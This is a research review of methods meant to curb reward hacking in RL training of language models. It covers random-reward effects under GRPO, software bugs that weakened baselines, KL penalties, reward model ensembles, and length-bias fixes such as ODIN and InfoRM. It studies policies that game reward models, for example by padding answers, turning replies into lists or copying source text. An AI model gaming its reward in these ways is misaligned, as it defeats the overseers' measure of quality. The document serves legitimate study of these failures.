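They attribute the rise in code to the training algorithm, GRPO. It samples several answers to a question and makes those that scored above the group's average more likely. It also clips each update to limit how much any token's probability can change. Under random rewards the updates should cancel out on average, but clipping appears to favour whatever the model already does often. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested this by comparing four algorithms. Two that follow the reward without such shortcuts left the model's score flat under random rewards. GRPO raised the score with one seed and lowered it with another, so a gain from random rewards may depend on which run a team reports.

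Another objection is that the test was already in Qwen's training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, cites an experiment in which models were given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked to complete the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems and Llama-3.1-8B only 3.8%. On a test that was not in the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' own results partly fit this account. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, the rewards that did not depend on true answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

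In *Mirage or Method?* (ICLR 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues argue that a model's familiarity with the kind of task matters more than contamination. They measure familiarity by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Their best evidence comes from a set of logic puzzles called Operation. Neither of their models could complete the text of these puzzles from memory, but both often solved them when given several attempts.

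| Model and test | Start | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | +30.2 | +16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | +55.2 | +26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 45.2 | +17.5 | −12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.5 | +6.1 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4 | +15.6 | +8.8 |

Random rewards helped both models on the puzzles and hurt them on unfamiliar tasks, while correct rewards helped everywhere. But Wu and colleagues may also have used a weak baseline. They start Qwen2.5-7B at 40.8% on MATH-500, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured it at 64.6%. Training with random rewards raised the score to 57.5%, still below Hochlehnert's baseline, and training with correct rewards raised it to 71.0%, only 6.4 points above that baseline. The Operation results could have the same flaw, because a model that can find many of the answers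 but presents them badly would score low on single attempts and much higher on pass@k. A weak baseline does not explain the losses on unfamiliar tasks as easily.

*Exploration vs Exploitation*, also at ICLR 2026, likewise finds that random rewards can help without contamination. Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest that random rewards harm a stronger model less because it gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They trained two versions of the model OLMo-2, saved at different points in its original training, on identical answers with identical random rewards. The later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9, although the same wrong answers were rewarded for both. With another set of answers, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6. The problems were synthetic, so leaked test questions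 are an unlikely cause.

Results in that experiment varied widely between runs. In the pairing where the later version gained 4.5 points on average, its best run out of 16 rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. A team that showed only its best seed could report a gain of more than 66 points from coin tosses.

*Checking the Checkers* regards the cause as an open question, since the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

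### Bugs that weakened only the older method

The weak baselines so far came from individual teams' choices, but a whole group of papers can also inherit the same error from shared software. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*. The standard way to train a reasoning model is supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. A series of papers had proposed blending the two stages, which is called mixed-policy training, and reported better results.

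Limozin and colleagues traced much of this advantage to two bugs. To save memory, training software splits a batch of examples into smaller pieces, computes an update from each piece, and adds the updates together before changing the model. In DeepSpeed, a widely used library, a bug from September 2024 discarded every piece except the first under one memory-saving setting. The other bug, in the program OpenRLHF, averaged the error within each piece and then averaged those averages. If one piece has 100 tokens with an average error of 2 and another has 900 with an average error of 1, the true average is 1.1, but this method gives 1.5. Neither bug stopped the training or produced a warning.

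Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately to measure the effect of each. With both present, the fine-tuned baseline averaged 48.3% on six tests. Fixing the averaging bug alone raised this to 49.1%, fixing the DeepSpeed bug alone raised it to 53.4%, and fixing both raised it to 54.0%. An independent program, verl, gave 53.8%. The new methods ran in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the DeepSpeed bug, the more serious of the two, lowered only the baseline's scores.

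When its first stage was done properly, the standard sequence averaged 57.0% on mathematics tests with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the best mixed-policy method, SRFT, had reported 53.2%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the standard sequence led by 43.7% to 21.5%. SRFT's baseline had been weak for a different reason, a learning rate ten times lower than in the other papers and a larger batch size. On tests outside mathematics, SRFT still led by 62.5% to 59.9%. Limozin and colleagues could not confirm the exact set-up of two of the five methods they compared, and they accept that a mixed stage might still help after proper fine-tuning.

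Replication might not have caught this error, because a second team using the same version of DeepSpeed with the same setting would have reproduced the low baseline and reached the same wrong conclusion. Limozin and colleagues recommend checking important results in independently written software.

### Comparisons that a reward hacking fix needs

None of these rates is an estimate for reward hacking fixes. McGreivy and Hakim's 79% comes from a field where the baseline is a specialised numerical method that machine learning researchers may not know how to choose. A reward hacking fix usually has to beat an untreated model or a KL penalty, which is easier to set up. Chandak and colleagues picked papers for their popularity, and Limozin and colleagues followed a cluster of papers that shared a training set-up. These audits also concern claims about speed or skill, whereas a fix has to reduce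 hacking as well. Weak baselines could be rarer or more common among fixes, but the same errors can still occur, particularly in the claim that a model keeps its intended skill.

A badly measured starting score can make a harmful fix look helpful. Suppose a model's correct starting score is 64%, but a team records 49%, trains the model with a fix and ends at 60%. The team will report a gain of 11 points, although the model got 4 points worse. Recording too low a starting score also weakens Wong and colleagues' rule that a run fails if it loses more than half of its starting accuracy. The cut-off should be 32%, but the recorded score lowers it to 24.5%. A run that ended at 28% would then pass when it should have failed. Even a correct starting score cannot replace a comparison with a training run without the loophole.

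The random-reward results are a reason to add a random or irrelevant treatment as a control. For a monitor that takes reward away from suspected hacks, the control would take it away from randomly chosen answers equally often. If hacking fell just as much, the reduction would not be due to how the monitor chose answers. This could plausibly happen, because if GRPO favours what a model already does often, noise in the reward might hold back a hack that starts out rare, as the one in Wong's coding environment did. A fix that works through a prompt needs an irrelevant prompt as its control, since irrelevant prompts can also have large effects. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes one that improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training.

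Such controls are practical. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) trained a model on synthetic logic problems and found that it also improved on other reasoning tests. To find out why, the researchers compared it with two models trained on the same budget, one with rewards unrelated to correctness and one fine-tuned on worked proofs. Only reinforcement learning with correct rewards produced the wider gains. The fine-tuned model scored higher on the synthetic problems, 97.3% against 90.3%, so testing on the training task alone would have made fine-tuning look like the better method.

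## KL penalties and reward model ensembles

Much of the evidence on KL penalties and reward model ensembles comes from one experimental design, in which a large reward model replaces human judges. This makes overoptimization easier to measure, but it also hides some of the errors that matter most for ensembles.

### A reward model in place of people

To see when a policy starts to exploit its proxy reward, researchers have to measure the true reward many times during training, and asking people each time would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. This "gold" model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those choices, then optimized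 a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

They optimized with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers to a prompt and returns the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases they used the KL divergence to measure how far the answers had moved from those of the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average, over the new answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed these curves:

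- Best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

Here the starting policy has a gold score of 0, a sets how fast that score rises at first, and b sets how much the proxy's errors lower it. Gao and colleagues fitted a and b separately for each method, and larger proxies had a smaller b.

For best-of-n sampling with a = 1 and b = 0.1, the slope of the gold score curve is 1 − 0.2d. The slope reaches zero at d = 5, so the score peaks there at 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5. It is back at 0 by d = 10. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, this gives d ≈ 2.7 and a gold score of about 1.4.

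Best-of-n sampling would need about 200 billion answers per prompt to reach a distance of 5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 25. Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000 answers, or d ≈ 3.2, where the gold score on the curve with b = 0.1 would still be rising. With b = 0.25, the score would peak at d = 2, after about 150 answers. An experiment that finds no overoptimization may therefore have stopped before the peak.

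The curves have held up fairly well. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 before testing it at n = 60,000, so they could not have fitted it to the later data. They also disclosed that they had dropped two very small proxies, which performed close to chance and did not fit the trend. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments in place of gold scores, the curve had half the error of a quadratic one.

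The gold model is a stand-in for human judgment. If it scores long answers higher and the proxies learn this from its labels, padding an answer raises the true reward as the experiment defines it. Gao and colleagues name the gap between the labels and what people want as the main limitation of their work.

### Whether a KL penalty beats stopping early

A KL penalty reduces the average proxy reward by β times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues varied β for a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any KL divergence, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty. The penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, which they compare to early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at each KL divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. They therefore set the penalty to zero in all other experiments.

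They add that the result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", the settings researchers choose before training. They mostly used default settings and tested one combination of model sizes.

If their result holds more widely, a KL penalty can still prevent harm, because a run that settles before the gold score peaks avoids the later decline. But a developer could get the same gold score by training without the penalty and stopping at the same KL distance. Either way, the developer has to choose β or the stopping point, and the proxy score is little help because it keeps rising after the gold score starts to fall.

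In a study of reward model ensembles, Coste and colleagues deliberately made 25% of the preference labels wrong. When they trained policies against single reward models, a KL penalty of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization but made the final gold score much lower. With two of their ensemble methods, a penalty of 0.01 eliminated overoptimization and barely reduced the gold score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) object to such comparisons in *Helping or Herding?* because longer training might find a policy with a higher reward than one taken halfway through a run, at the same KL divergence. They therefore trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each penalty strength. They raise the objection about Coste and colleagues, but it also applies to Gao and colleagues, who compared penalties at KL divergences reached during training.

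### When rare errors are enormous

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether a KL penalty could guarantee a good outcome even in theory. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. Whether the penalty can guarantee a good outcome depends on how often the starting policy produces outputs with enormous errors.

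An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose this chance is 1/t³, and a policy raises it to 10/t while otherwise behaving as before. The average proxy reward rises by at least about 10 points, because a fraction 10/t of the answers now have errors of at least t. The table compares the KL divergence this requires with that of a light-tailed case, in which the chance of an error above t is e^(−t).

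| Error threshold t | Share of answers above it after the change | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the policy can gain 10 points by hacking less and less often but more and more severely, while the KL penalty shrinks towards zero. No value of β prevents this. The true reward hardly changes, because the policy behaves as it did before in almost every answer. With a light tail, the KL penalty stays at about 10, so it works as intended.

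Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed, weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit, provided the error is independent of the true reward and the true reward has no upper bound. They concede that independence seems to fail in practice. Reward models appear to be light-tailed, so under independence the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments should have kept rising, but it fell. Kwa and colleagues think answers with large errors also tend to have features that make them worse.

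They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B. Most of the scores looked close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, but Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would give unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence they found in 1% of its answers would gain less than 0.03 points of reward at a KL divergence of about 13. They could not search every sequence, so larger errors may exist.

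Catastrophic Goodhart therefore proves that a certain kind of failure is possible, but there is little evidence that it happens in current reward models. Even with heavy-tailed errors, the theorem shows only that bad policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely move far from the starting policy than find one of them. The proof does refute the idea that a small KL divergence guarantees a safe policy.

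Rewards in RLVR are often pass or fail, so they are bounded and can't have heavy tails. A KL penalty can still be too weak to stop a hack. In Wong's coding environment, the model tried the loophole in 0.09% of its answers before training. A policy that hacked the same way in every answer would have a KL divergence of log(1/0.0009), or about 7, from the starting model. If a pass is worth one point, a penalty with β = 0.01 subtracts only 0.07 points. To cancel a gain of 0.8 points, β would need to be about 0.11, and a penalty that strong would also discourage the model from learning to solve problems it rarely solved before.

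### More caution, more hacking?

A KL penalty rests on the assumption that a policy close to its starting model is less likely to exploit the reward model. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report the opposite for a related form of caution. They trained Qwen3-14B in two stages, starting with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They produced three policies in this stage by using three values of DPO's own β, which holds the policy close to a reference model.

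In the second stage, each policy answered school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The proxy reward was the average score from three small reward models, and the true reward was the share of correct final answers. Sahoo and colleagues divided each reward by its starting value, then subtracted the true reward from the proxy. Their measure of hacking damage adds up this gap over the parts of the run where the proxy was ahead.

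| Conservatism in the first stage (β) | Hacking damage in the second stage |
|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 |

Sahoo and colleagues present this as a perfect correlation with p < 0.05. But three values can be ordered in six ways, so a perfect increase would occur by chance one time in six. They report no repeated runs with other seeds, although they recommend at least three in their own protocol.

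The measure of damage is also fragile. In the run with the lowest β, the gap fell as low as −3 million, most likely because the first accuracy reading was zero, which would make the formula divide later readings by a tiny constant. Negative gaps do not count as damage, so a faulty first reading could have kept that run's total low and helped create the trend.

Even if the trend is real, its cause is unclear. A second penalty, applied during the online stage, also got stronger as β rose, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the earlier conservative training. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that high conservatism makes answers less varied and the reward models less reliable. Disagreement among the reward models did rise, from 1.80 to 2.09, but entropy, their measure of variety, was almost the same for all three policies, at 0.81 to 0.82. They also state a proposition that entropy falls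 as β rises, but the proof in their appendix derives the opposite.

The study is weak evidence against the assumption that caution early in training prevents hacking later, though it is a reason to test that assumption. It also provides little evidence about an ordinary KL penalty, because it doesn't compare different strengths of the online penalty for the same starting policy.

### Three ways to combine scores

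A KL penalty leaves the reward model's errors in place and limits how far the policy can go to find them. An ensemble is meant to reduce the errors themselves. Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining the scores that several reward models give an answer:

- Mean scoring takes the average.
- Worst-case scoring takes the lowest score.
- Uncertainty-weighted scoring takes the average and subtracts λ times the variance of the scores, so disagreement lowers the reward.

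The table applies these rules to three invented answers, with five reward models and λ = 0.5. Only the first answer is good.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Fools one model | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Fools all five | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Mean scoring ranks the answer overrated by one model above the honest answer, but the two cautious rules do not. No rule helps when all five models overrate the same answer, because their scores agree. The benefit of an ensemble therefore depends on how often its members make the same mistakes.

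### "Eliminates" and "do not eliminate"

Coste and colleagues adopted Gao's design with open models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, their policy 1.4 billion and most of their proxies 44 million. Each ensemble had five proxies, which started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human judges.

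In best-of-n sampling, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring produced no overoptimization, but mean scoring led to overoptimization when labels were noisy. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it.

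Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences instead. Their tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant and writing factually consistent news summaries. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model for each task. This let them compare a "finetune ensemble", whose members share the same pretraining, with a "pretrain ensemble", whose members were pretrained separately.

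Finetune and pretrain ensembles both helped. When the largest of these reward models selected from sampled summaries of Reddit posts, the selected summaries beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a finetune ensemble and 90% with a pretrain ensemble, as scored by a larger reward model. In reinforcement learning, the scores from this larger model eventually fell in many runs with single models and finetune ensembles, but rarely with pretrain ensembles.

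The larger judge was trained on the same human preferences as the reward models it was evaluating, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM-2, a language model not trained on those preferences, to compare answers. Its comparisons confirmed that ensembles helped but revealed more hacking in reinforcement learning than the larger judge had.

They then looked for specific hacks that pretrain ensembles failed to stop, and found five:

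- The assistant wrote lists in about half of its answers, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- These summaries also copied much longer stretches of the original post.
- News summaries became shorter when the policy trained for factual consistency.
- News summaries also left out more numbers.

The ensemble's members shared these tendencies, so combining their scores did not help. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models' scores differ in useful ways on answers like those in their training data, but can all be wrong in the same direction when the policy's answers move far from that data.

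### Why the test beds disagree

Both papers found that ensembles usually beat single reward models, and their results are closer than "eliminates" and "do not eliminate" imply. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, but in reinforcement learning they also needed a KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues saw scores fall mainly in reinforcement learning, which moved their policies much further from where they started.

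Part of the remaining difference comes from how far each team optimized the policy. Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt, which corresponds to d ≈ 2.9. Suppose an ensemble lowers b from 0.25 to 0.1 in the earlier example, which moves the peak from d = 2 to d = 5. An experiment that stopped at d = 2.9 would then show a clear decline with a single model and none with the ensemble, even though the ensemble had only delayed it. This may not be what happened, but "no overoptimization observed" is a safer description of the result than "eliminated".

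The labels matter more. Coste and colleagues' noisy labels were a mild test for an ensemble, because flipping a random quarter of the labels adds noise without systematically favouring any kind of answer. Human judges can have consistent leanings, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, and every reward model trained on their choices can learn and exaggerate the same leaning.

How each team defined true reward also affected which hacks it could detect. In Coste and colleagues' main results, a policy counts as hacking only if its gold score falls. If the gold model scores lists more highly, a policy that turns every answer into a list appears to improve. Eisenstein and colleagues counted lists, characters and numbers directly and compared many of these counts with the human data, so they could find hacks that a judge with the same biases would reward.

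The type of ensemble can't explain the disagreement. Coste and colleagues reported the stronger success, yet they used only finetune ensembles, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be the weaker type. The teams also disagree about how to combine scores. Worst-case scoring, which takes the minimum, was among Coste and colleagues' best methods, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that it did worse than their other rules and that the mean was usually at or near the top. Neither team tested the same ensemble with both synthetic and human labels, which would be the most direct way to settle the question.

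### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five reward models needs about five times the memory and computation of one model to score an answer. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) instead fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained model, with slightly different settings, and average their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The resulting single model needs no more memory or computation to run than any one of them. This works because models with the same pretraining stay similar enough that the averaged model performs at least as well as the individual models do on average.

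On a summarization task, a policy trained with WARM beat a policy trained with one ordinary reward model 79.4% of the time, according to an automatic judge. This headline result doesn't compare WARM with an ensemble that combines scores. The WARM paper's main plot of reward hacking includes WARM with two, six and ten members, but the ordinary ensemble with only two. The independent measure of quality also eventually declines with WARM. Adding members raises it and delays the decline, but doesn't prevent reward hacking. All the members share their pretraining, so WARM lacks the kind of variety that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests.

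*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compared these methods independently. In iterated RLHF, researchers collect new preferences on the policy's latest answers, train a new reward model and repeat. Averaging the scores of the reward models from all rounds did not perform significantly better than using only the latest one. Averaging their weights gave about the same results as averaging their scores, except at intermediate KL divergences. Both methods improved significantly from the first round to the fourth.

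The result only partly tests the original claims, because the reward models were trained on data from different rounds, whereas Coste and colleagues and Ramé and colleagues trained all ensemble members on the same data. The finding about mean scoring also fits Coste and colleagues' results, in which the mean was the least reliable of the three rules. It doesn't contradict their claims for worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring.

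Studies from 2026 add less direct evidence. Sahoo and colleagues used the mean of three reward models and still measured some hacking in every run, but they did not compare this with using only one reward model. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) is mainly a theoretical analysis of how evaluators' errors vary together. It does not present the mean as the best way to combine scores, or this shared variation as a complete model of how a policy exploits its evaluators.

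### What later papers repeat

Comparing how later papers introduce these fixes can show whether the papers report the limitations along with the claims. The comparison here uses eight papers from 2024 to 2026 that discuss or use reward model ensembles. The sample is small and not random, since the papers were found by searching for work on this subject. The comparison covers only the passages that introduce, use or assess ensembles, so it may miss limitations mentioned elsewhere in a paper.

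*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reports both parts of Eisenstein and colleagues' result, that varied pretraining helps and that all ensemble members still share some failures. *PIRA* (2025) cites Eisenstein and Coste together for "partial robustness", which is accurate but doesn't explain why the robustness is only partial. The study of iterated RLHF reports its own finding that using the ensemble mean brought no significant gain.

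Four other papers do not mention the errors that ensemble members share. Ramé and colleagues state that ensembles mitigate hacking, but object that they need too many computing resources and don't handle wrong labels well. Zhang and colleagues, who developed AdvPO, also focus on computing resources. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) describes ensembles as a way to make reward models more robust and uses all three of Coste and colleagues' rules as baselines. It also tries several values of λ for the uncertainty-weighted rule, a sensible precaution against a weak baseline. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) makes the strongest claim for ensembles, introducing worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring as methods that "have been proved to be more effective". Sahoo and colleagues, the eighth case, cite neither Coste nor Eisenstein,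 although their experiment depends on an ensemble.

An older negative result was also obscured by a later citation. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Gleave and Irving reported in 2022 that reward model ensembles had not worked for them, and suspected that the members were too alike because they shared a pretrained model. Coste and colleagues cite the same work as an exploration of ensembles for choosing which answers people should label, without mentioning that the results were negative. Those results did not contradict Coste and colleagues' claim, which was about a different use of ensembles, but the suspected cause was the weakness that Eisenstein and colleagues later demonstrated.

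Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance also seems to have been overlooked. Their abstract says they studied the penalty but omits the result, which appears in the introduction and a short later section. Kwa and colleagues cite the paper as evidence for keeping the KL divergence small. The evidence supports limiting the divergence, but it does not show that a penalty works better than stopping early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the rise and fall of the gold score, and the 2024 study of direct alignment methods uses Gao and colleagues' formula. Sahoo and colleagues misreport the main result as a steady decline in true performance, when Gao and colleagues found a rise followed by a fall. None of these four passages mentions the penalty result, and Sahoo and colleagues do not cite *Catastrophic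 Goodhart* either.

This small sample shows that researchers can overlook a negative result even after it is published, especially when it takes up a few paragraphs in a paper about something else. The sample is too small to show how often this happens.

### Grading the two fixes

KL penalties are supported within limits, a grade that allows for some loss of skill. In Coste and colleagues' tests, a strong enough penalty stopped overoptimization but lowered the final gold score. The narrower claim that a penalty works better than stopping early should get a lower grade. Gao and colleagues' result contradicts it, but they tested only one combination of models and warned that the result may depend on hyperparameters. Repeating the comparison with fully trained policies and several seeds would show how far to trust that result.

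Reward model ensembles are also graded "supported within limits". Eisenstein and colleagues independently tested finetune ensembles and confirmed that they usually beat single reward models, but did not confirm that they eliminate overoptimization. The grade applies to ensembles as a family and does not distinguish between versions. Pretrain ensembles have the best results on human preferences, but the evidence for them here comes from the team that built them, so they remain "not independently tested". That team released its 15 pretrained models, so others can test the method without repeating the most expensive step. WARM's original claim is also "not independently tested", because the independent comparison averaged models trained on different data.

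## Redesigned reward models and reshaped rewards

An ensemble can't remove a bias that all its members share, such as a preference for long answers. Researchers have therefore tried to remove such biases from the reward model itself or to limit the reward a policy can get by exploiting them. Much of this work concerns length, which is easy to measure and which policies commonly exploit.

### A reward for length and nothing else

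Early RLHF researchers noticed that answers grew longer during training but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, ran a comparison that earlier work had left out. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, but replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. An answer of n tokens earned 1 − |n/L − 1|, where L is a target length. With L = 156, an answer of 156 tokens earns 1, and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens earns 0.5.

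The table shows how often each method's answers beat those of the starting model, according to a panel of simulated judges built on OpenAI models. The method in the last column involves no training and simply picks the longest of eight answers from the starting model.

| Preference data | Learned reward model | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (long answers to general questions) | 58% | 56% | 48% |
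| Stack (technical questions) | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD (conversations) | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length formula did about as well as the learned reward models. The judges may have liked long answers, but the last column suggests that this doesn't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-trained model's answers averaged 118 tokens and won more often than the longest of eight answers, which averaged 141. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty helped. Without it, the length-only reward scored 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. The penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy may have learned to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

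RLHF could still have taught these models something besides length, but a 58% win rate over the starting model is poor evidence that a reward model has learned to recognise quality, because a formula that doesn't use the answer's content can achieve the same rate. Singhal and colleagues also compared answers of similar length, in bands of 20 tokens. Better scores within bands accounted for 53% of the rise in reward on Stack, 27% on RLCD and only 2% on WebGPT, and longer answers accounted for the rest.

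### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

The preference data favour long answers only slightly. Always picking the longer answer matches the label 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Yet when Singhal and colleagues scored eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

They looked for the cause by tracking how confident the reward models were about each training pair. Confidence stayed near zero on most pairs, so the models had learned little from them. In most of the pairs the models became confident about, the preferred response was the longer one, and most of their confident mistakes came from favoring the longer response. Length is easy to learn, and a reward model that struggles to judge quality can rely on it instead. Polished formatting may work in a similar way.

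Singhal and colleagues tried to correct the length bias, with mixed results. They balanced the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT this removed the correlation with length but cut the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed. On Stack the policy's answers became shorter than the starting model's, and the judges preferred them to those from standard PPO 57% of the time. A team that tested balancing only on Stack could have published it as a successful fix. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward worked even less reliably, and on two of the three datasets the reward failed to rise during training. Singhal and colleagues kept those runs in their table as blank entries, so readers can see that they failed.

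### ODIN and the discarded output

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model two outputs, Q for quality and L for length, and trains their sum to predict which answer people preferred. The loss also includes the term |ρ(Q, length)| − ρ(L, length), where ρ is the correlation within a batch of answers. This term reaches its minimum of −1 when Q is uncorrelated with length and L is perfectly correlated with it. Another term discourages the two outputs from relying on the same internal features. *ODIN* then discards L and trains the policy on Q alone.

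In their tests, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out preferences slipped only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The results look weaker when the test pairs are split by which answer was longer:

| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| People preferred the longer answer (66% of pairs) | 86.8% correct | 82.4% correct |
| People preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% correct | 45.4% correct |

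ODIN still got most of the second group wrong. Combining the rows shows that it picked the longer answer in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model and 66% for people. It favoured the longer answer within pairs even though its reward had a near-zero correlation with length across all answers.

Chen and colleagues compared policies with unusual care. They trained Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, with many different settings, plotted GPT-4's verdicts against average answer length, and compared the best results at each length. They gave the ordinary reward model extra help, including length penalties, limits on the reward and a larger tuning budget, but ODIN still did better at every length from 210 tokens upwards. Eight college students also preferred ODIN's answers when lengths were similar, though each comparison used only 60 prompts.

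### InfoRM and the information bottleneck

ODIN's developers have to know which bias they want to remove. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, try to filter out everything that is irrelevant to people's preferences, without naming it in advance. Their reward model compresses the input X, a prompt with its answers, into an internal code S, and predicts the preference Y from S alone. Training maximises

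I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards a code that predicts the preference. The second charges for anything else the code retains about the input, at a price set by β. In practice, the model adds random noise to the code and pays a penalty for making the code stand out from that noise, so a detail is worth keeping only if it improves the predictions enough.

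This approach has a weakness against length bias. If judges usually pick the longer answer, length helps predict their choices, so the formula rewards the model for keeping that information. A bottleneck should work better against accidental features of the training data that do little to predict what people prefer.

In simulations with a gold reward model, the gold score kept rising with InfoRM but fell with a standard reward model. Miao and colleagues also trained on real preferences and had GPT-4 compare the resulting policies. InfoRM won more often than it lost against all five opponents on all four test sets, and the opponents' learning rates and KL penalties had been tuned. Its margins varied widely. On prompts that asked for help, it beat a standard reward model by 54.5% to 12.0%, with the rest tied, but on one test set it beat WARM by only 30.3% to 29.2%. Miao and colleagues cite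 ODIN but did not include it in their main comparisons, possibly because both papers first appeared in February 2024.

InfoRM is also meant to detect hacking. Miao and colleagues found that its internal codes for hacked answers tend to lie far from those for ordinary answers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports the same pattern using a distance measure that accounts for how much ordinary answers vary. Both papers used GPT-4 to decide which answers were hacked, so they can't show whether the method would catch hacks that GPT-4 misses.

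### RRM and answers to the wrong question

Liu et al. change the training data instead. Their method, RRM, adds pairs that include answers written for other prompts, so the reward model has to check whether an answer fits the question and can't rely only on features such as length or format. Accuracy rose from 80.61% to 84.15% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two fixed answers.

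That removes almost a fifth of the errors, but RewardBench does not train a policy to search for the remaining ones. Accuracy and resistance to hacking can also move in opposite directions. ODIN reports a slight drop in accuracy but better policies.

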